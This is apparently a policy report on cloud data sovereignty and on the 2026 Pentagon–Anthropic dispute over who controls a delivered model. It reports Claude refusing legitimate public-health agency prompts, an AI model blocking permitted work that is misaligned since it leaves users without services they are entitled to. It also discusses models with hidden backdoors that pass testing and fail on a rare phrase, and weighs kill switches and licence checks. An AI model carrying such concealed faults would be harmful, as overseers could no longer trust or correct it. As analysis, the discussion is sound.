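European governments have been more concerned about their own data than about model weights. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard two witnesses from Microsoft France. The French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. The senators asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's explicit agreement. He said he could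 not.

The question was about data from schools, town halls and other bodies that buy through a central French purchasing agency. According to Heise's *Not sovereign*, Carniaux added that such a transfer had never happened and that Microsoft could refuse a request only if it was formally unfounded. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Microsoft tries to redirect requests to the customer, and that Microsoft said none had affected a European company in recent years.

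The answer accurately described the law, though critics treated it as a confession. No company subject to US courts could honestly have promised more. Microsoft's record suggests that such orders are rare for European organisations, but it does not show what would happen in a serious dispute between governments. The public also has to rely on Microsoft for much of the evidence, because courts can forbid disclosure.

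The Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada is among the critics. Its special report on Canadian data, BSIA (2026), warns that US authorities can compel the disclosure of Canadian government data, including defence communications, without review by a Canadian court or notice to the Canadian government. It calls this "not a hypothetical risk". The legal power is real, but the phrase does not distinguish between having that power and using it. The objection about Canadian courts is stronger. Even if an American judge applies a demanding standard, the Canadian government has no say in that standard and may never learn of the order.

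### European clouds and European key holders

One European response is to have local companies or local staff run the cloud. The designs differ in who owns the operator.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud has its own German companies and staff in the European Union, but Amazon owns it, so a US court could still ask whether Amazon controls the data. Amazon could reduce that control by preventing its American staff from accessing the systems, though it would still own the subsidiary and appoint its managers. Under the Justice Department's guidance, the answer depends on the facts of each case.

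In France, S3NS, controlled by the French company Thales, runs Google's cloud technology, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. The American company supplies the software but does not own the operator, so it has a better argument that the data is outside its control. The operator still depends on the American company for updates. An update could in principle contain code that exports data, so the operator has to inspect what it installs.

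France certifies secure clouds under a scheme called SecNumCloud, which includes safeguards against legal demands from outside the EU. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with EU-wide rules on sovereignty. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) describes four tiers and says no American provider can legally meet the standards. That claim seems too sweeping, because a report by EU governments says the proposal is meant to keep most of the market open to like-minded partners. The governments hope to adopt the proposal in late 2027.

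American companies and officials object to these rules. *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that shutting American firms out of sensitive cloud work undermines the partnership that transatlantic security depends on. On 23 November 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act by 19 December, according to *Reuters* (EconoTimes, 2026), an account of the news agency's report. Rubio wrote that the Act "should not be conflated with China's data access rules".

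Providers have a good point about double standards. The Justice Department lists France, Ireland, Britain and Canada among many countries that claim the power to demand data from abroad, and a cybercrime treaty requires its more than 60 members to have such laws for companies in their territory. But the largest cloud companies are American, so the American law affects far more of the world's data than France's does.

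Another response is to keep using an American cloud but have a European company hold the wrapping key. This works well for stored data. If the key holder has no business in the United States and the provider has no data key in use, an order to the provider produces only an encrypted file. A US court might have jurisdiction over a large European security company with American customers, so a small local one may be a better choice. The protection ends when someone loads the data, so for a model that answers users all day, a European operator or a trusted execution environment gives more protection than a European key.

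How much these protections help depends on who developed the model. A French developer could use a European cloud or key holder to keep its weights from American investigators. A French ministry that runs an American model on a European cloud can protect its prompts in the same way, but the developer still has the original weights in the United States, where investigators can ask for them. The ministry has more reason to worry about losing access to the model. If the developer holds the key to the copy in France, the US government could order it to stop releasing that key. Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after an American export-control directive, shows that a government can interrupt a service without obtaining any data.

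### Other compulsory powers

Laws other than the CLOUD Act may matter more for a model that a government considers strategically important. A later French Senate report also lists the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, both American, as sources of concern. Section 702 of FISA was designed for collecting foreigners' communications with the help of American providers. A special court approves the programme's rules but not each target. An American developer is not a lawful target under that section. A foreign developer that stores weights with an American provider has less protection, although nobody has publicly shown that the government has used the section to obtain weights. The executive order governs the intelligence agencies' own collection and does not by itself oblige a company to help.

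The US government may also want to use a model rather than obtain evidence from it. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, against Anthropic.

British law deals with decryption more directly than the CLOUD Act. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with a judge's approval, give a communications company a secret technical capability notice. The notice can require the company to keep the ability to remove encryption applied by it or on its behalf. After Apple reportedly received one in early 2025, it withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British customers instead of building a backdoor. A notice might require a cloud provider to keep a way to decrypt disks it encrypts itself. A developer that encrypts its weights before uploading them, and keeps the key, would have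 a good argument that the provider's notice does not cover the weights.

American developers face the same problem in reverse when they send weights abroad. Bedrock runs Claude from Stockholm, and Microsoft appears to run leading models in the United Arab Emirates. A foreign government can serve an order on the local company that operates the machines, or send police to seize the machines. CLOUD Act agreements give some protection, because a foreign government may not use these agreements to target US persons. But they do not stop it from using its own law, even if that forces the company to break either that law or an American one.

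Keeping the wrapping key in the United States helps if police remove disks from a foreign data centre, but not if they seize machines that are running the model. The developer could shut the machines down remotely if it learned of the seizure order in time, but a local operator under a secrecy order might not be allowed to warn the developer.

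## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who can change or stop a model after delivery

In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic went to court over the department's decision to ban Claude from its systems. The case raised the question of how much control a developer keeps over a model once a customer has it. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could do neither, because other companies ran the model on systems Anthropic could not reach. Two courts came to opposite conclusions.

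### The contract and the deadline

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through platforms that Anthropic's partners run. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for these models allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike on its own.

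In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract clause permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

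Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

### Anthropic's access to a delivered model

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Anthropic, made the technical case against the company in a four-page memo. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in a sworn declaration.

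| Michael's concern | Ramasamy's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot access a deployed model or shut it down |
| Anthropic could alter Claude's behaviour during an operation | Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one |
| Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model does not change on its own |
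| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it |

Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

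Before deployment, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test the model with prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. A new version of Claude therefore needs the customer's approval before it can affect an operation.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the government had not rebutted this evidence. Ramasamy works for Anthropic, but the government could have contradicted him if he was wrong, because it and its contractors have access to the systems where Claude runs. It never explained how Anthropic could get into those systems, and retreated to the narrower claim that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. In May, the government's lawyer Sharon Swingle still told the appeals court that Anthropic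 had the technical ability to interfere with critical military operations, according to Courthouse News.

### Training before delivery, a contract afterwards

Ramasamy's evidence suggests that Anthropic kept no key to the Pentagon's copies and required no licence renewals, since either would have let it stop the model. The partners or the Pentagon presumably hold any keys, though Lin did not say who does.

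Anthropic therefore has to exert influence before delivery, mainly through training, which affects what Claude will refuse. After delivery, the usage policy is only a contract term. If the Pentagon used Claude for prohibited surveillance, Anthropic would find out only if someone told it. It could then go to court or decline to supply the next model, but the delivered model would keep working.

At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic had not built the ban on autonomous warfare into the model. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said this was not currently possible, because the model would need to detect whether a human was involved in the decision. A request to identify vehicles in a photograph, for example, could come from an analyst or from a weapon. The model receives only what the surrounding software sends it, and the customer or its contractor controls that software.

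Attested key release could in principle fill this gap. Anthropic could release the data key only to software that requires a person to confirm each strike. But Anthropic would then have to review and approve the military's software, which would give it much more say over operations than it asked for.

The Pentagon already thought Anthropic wanted too much say in operations. Michael wrote in his memo that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. Claude would have run whether or not anyone called, so this requirement was not a technical veto. It could still matter to a commander who intended to honour the contract and needed an answer quickly.

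Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

### The Defense Production Act threat

Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security. He designated the company a risk instead, so neither court had to decide whether the Act would have let him compel it.

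An order under the Act would have added little to the Pentagon's technical control over the copies it was already using. It would have overridden the two contractual bans, but Claude might still have refused some requests because of its training. A contractor with readable weights could try to retrain the model to refuse less, though its agreement with Anthropic presumably forbids this.

The Pentagon had more to gain from an order covering future models, or one that made Anthropic do the retraining. Either order would require the company's staff, computing power and methods, which the Pentagon could not get by seizing a key. Engineers working under compulsion might also do the work badly, and the Pentagon would struggle to tell.

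Lin took the threat as a sign that the Pentagon did not fear sabotage, since it had considered treating the same company as essential. She also pointed out that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon could have needed Anthropic's models while distrusting the company, but a government that expected Anthropic to poison its models would have had little reason to make it supply more of them.

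### How the two courts treated Anthropic's control

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The cases concerned different laws, and MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had stressed this after losing in California.

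| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of sabotage, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | No access after delivery, and no sign that it would sabotage a model beforehand | Restrictions trained into Claude could stop it from doing what the Pentagon needed |
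| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

The majority did not need to find that Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas suggested at the hearing setting aside the "kill switch" and considering the Pentagon's other worry, that the model was unpredictable. Katsas emphasised in his opinion that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. He added that the disagreement over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

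Lin examined one of the refusals the government had relied on, in which Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that training can interfere with a customer's work, which Anthropic does not deny, but it is poor evidence that the company would secretly train a military model to fail.

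It is harder to say whether the Pentagon's tests would catch such a model. Testers can try only a small fraction of possible prompts, and they cannot read a model's weights as they would a program's source code. A model might behave well in every test and then fail when it encounters a rare phrase. Lin noted that the Pentagon had not explained why its testing was inadequate. However, nobody showed that testing could rule out a hidden fault.

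This problem exists with every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was its distrust of Anthropic. A signed promise to allow all lawful uses would not solve the problem, because a developer willing to sabotage a model could also break that promise. Lin similarly noted that, on the government's own account, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

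The majority's case is stronger if the risk is open refusal rather than sabotage. A military planner has reason to avoid a model that may decline lawful orders, whatever the developer's motives. But the Pentagon could have avoided that risk by choosing another supplier, a right that Anthropic said it had never challenged. The two courts disagreed over whether the Pentagon could also use a law about supply-chain threats.

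Henderson thought it could not. She concluded that the law did not authorise the action, and so did not reach Anthropic's free-speech claim, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology industry group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Its concern is reasonable, because a developer that gives up all access to a model after delivery will still have trained it.

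On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to grant the request, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Morse thinks it will probably do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California.

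### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had much more power over its commercial models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. On Bedrock, it did so by asking AWS to revoke access.

Anthropic may have cut off American users because it had no quick way to tell them apart from foreign ones. On Bedrock, AWS manages customer accounts, and Anthropic cannot see customers' prompts. An American company's account may also serve employees abroad, or foreign employees in the United States. To block only foreign users, AWS would have had to identify them, perhaps with help from each customer.

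Access to the two models returned after the government, according to Anthropic, lifted its restrictions (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom*). Customers could not have restored access sooner with their own keys on Bedrock, because those keys do not control the base model.

Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that it had no "kill switch" for the military's Claude. The June withdrawal does not contradict this, because AWS carried out Anthropic's request on a commercial service. But it suggests that a developer with no access to a model can still ask the partner running it to turn it off, a possibility that Ramasamy's evidence leaves open.

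A partner that received such a request about the Pentagon's copy would have to choose between its supplier and a military customer. Amazon and Google each owned at least 10 percent of Anthropic's stock in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), but both would risk losing government business if they cut off a model during a war. Trump had threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. A partner would probably keep Claude running unless its contract with Anthropic clearly required otherwise.

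### Whether the developer should keep a way to stop the model

A developer that wants more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov could keep the wrapping key or require the software to renew a licence. The table compares these choices for a model on a customer's or contractor's machines, assuming the software enforces a 24-hour licence.

| Event | No control after delivery | Developer keeps the wrapping key | Licence that expires daily |
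|---|---|---|---|
| The customer breaks the usage policy | The developer can sue or withhold its next model | The developer can stop the model from loading again | The developer can stop the model within a day |
| A thief copies the encrypted weights | The customer or contractor has to protect the key | The thief also needs the data key or the developer's approval | The thief also needs the data key or an approved machine with a valid licence |
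| A government orders the developer to cut off the customer | The customer keeps its working copy | The customer can run the model until it has to reload it | The customer loses the model within a day |
| The developer goes out of business or the connection fails | The model keeps working | The model cannot load again | The model stops within a day |

Both kinds of control can help until a thief has readable weights. They also let the developer act against misuse without relying on a court, which is the best argument for keeping some control, especially over a model that could help people make weapons or break into computer systems. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and much of that use was secret. Even if Anthropic had learned of a violation, it might have struggled to prove it in court, and a judgment might have come years too late. Amodei also argued that developers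 understand how their models fail, which is a reason to give them some say over the most dangerous uses.

The customer's best argument is that it cannot safely depend on a model that another company can stop. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of an essential technology. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. The dispute he describes is contractual, but a licence check would let the developer stop the model from running. An air force that had built Claude into its planning could lose it because of a disagreement over a clause, or because someone had broken into the developer's key service. The argument is stronger for customers outside the United States, because the American government could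 order the developer to withhold the key even if the developer wanted to keep supplying them.

The two sides could agree that the developer may stop key release at once if someone steals the weights, but that the customer gets several months to find another model if they disagree about the usage policy. An independent key-release authority could enforce this agreement, but someone would have to decide whether a theft had happened, and an American authority would still have to obey orders from the US government.

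A military is unlikely to accept even this for a system it needs in combat, where a lost connection could stop the model. It will probably insist on a copy that runs without the developer's permission, as the Pentagon apparently had. A developer with firm limits must therefore decide before delivery whether it trusts the customer to respect them. After delivery, its main leverage is the ability to withhold the next model, which matters as long as the customer wants an upgrade.
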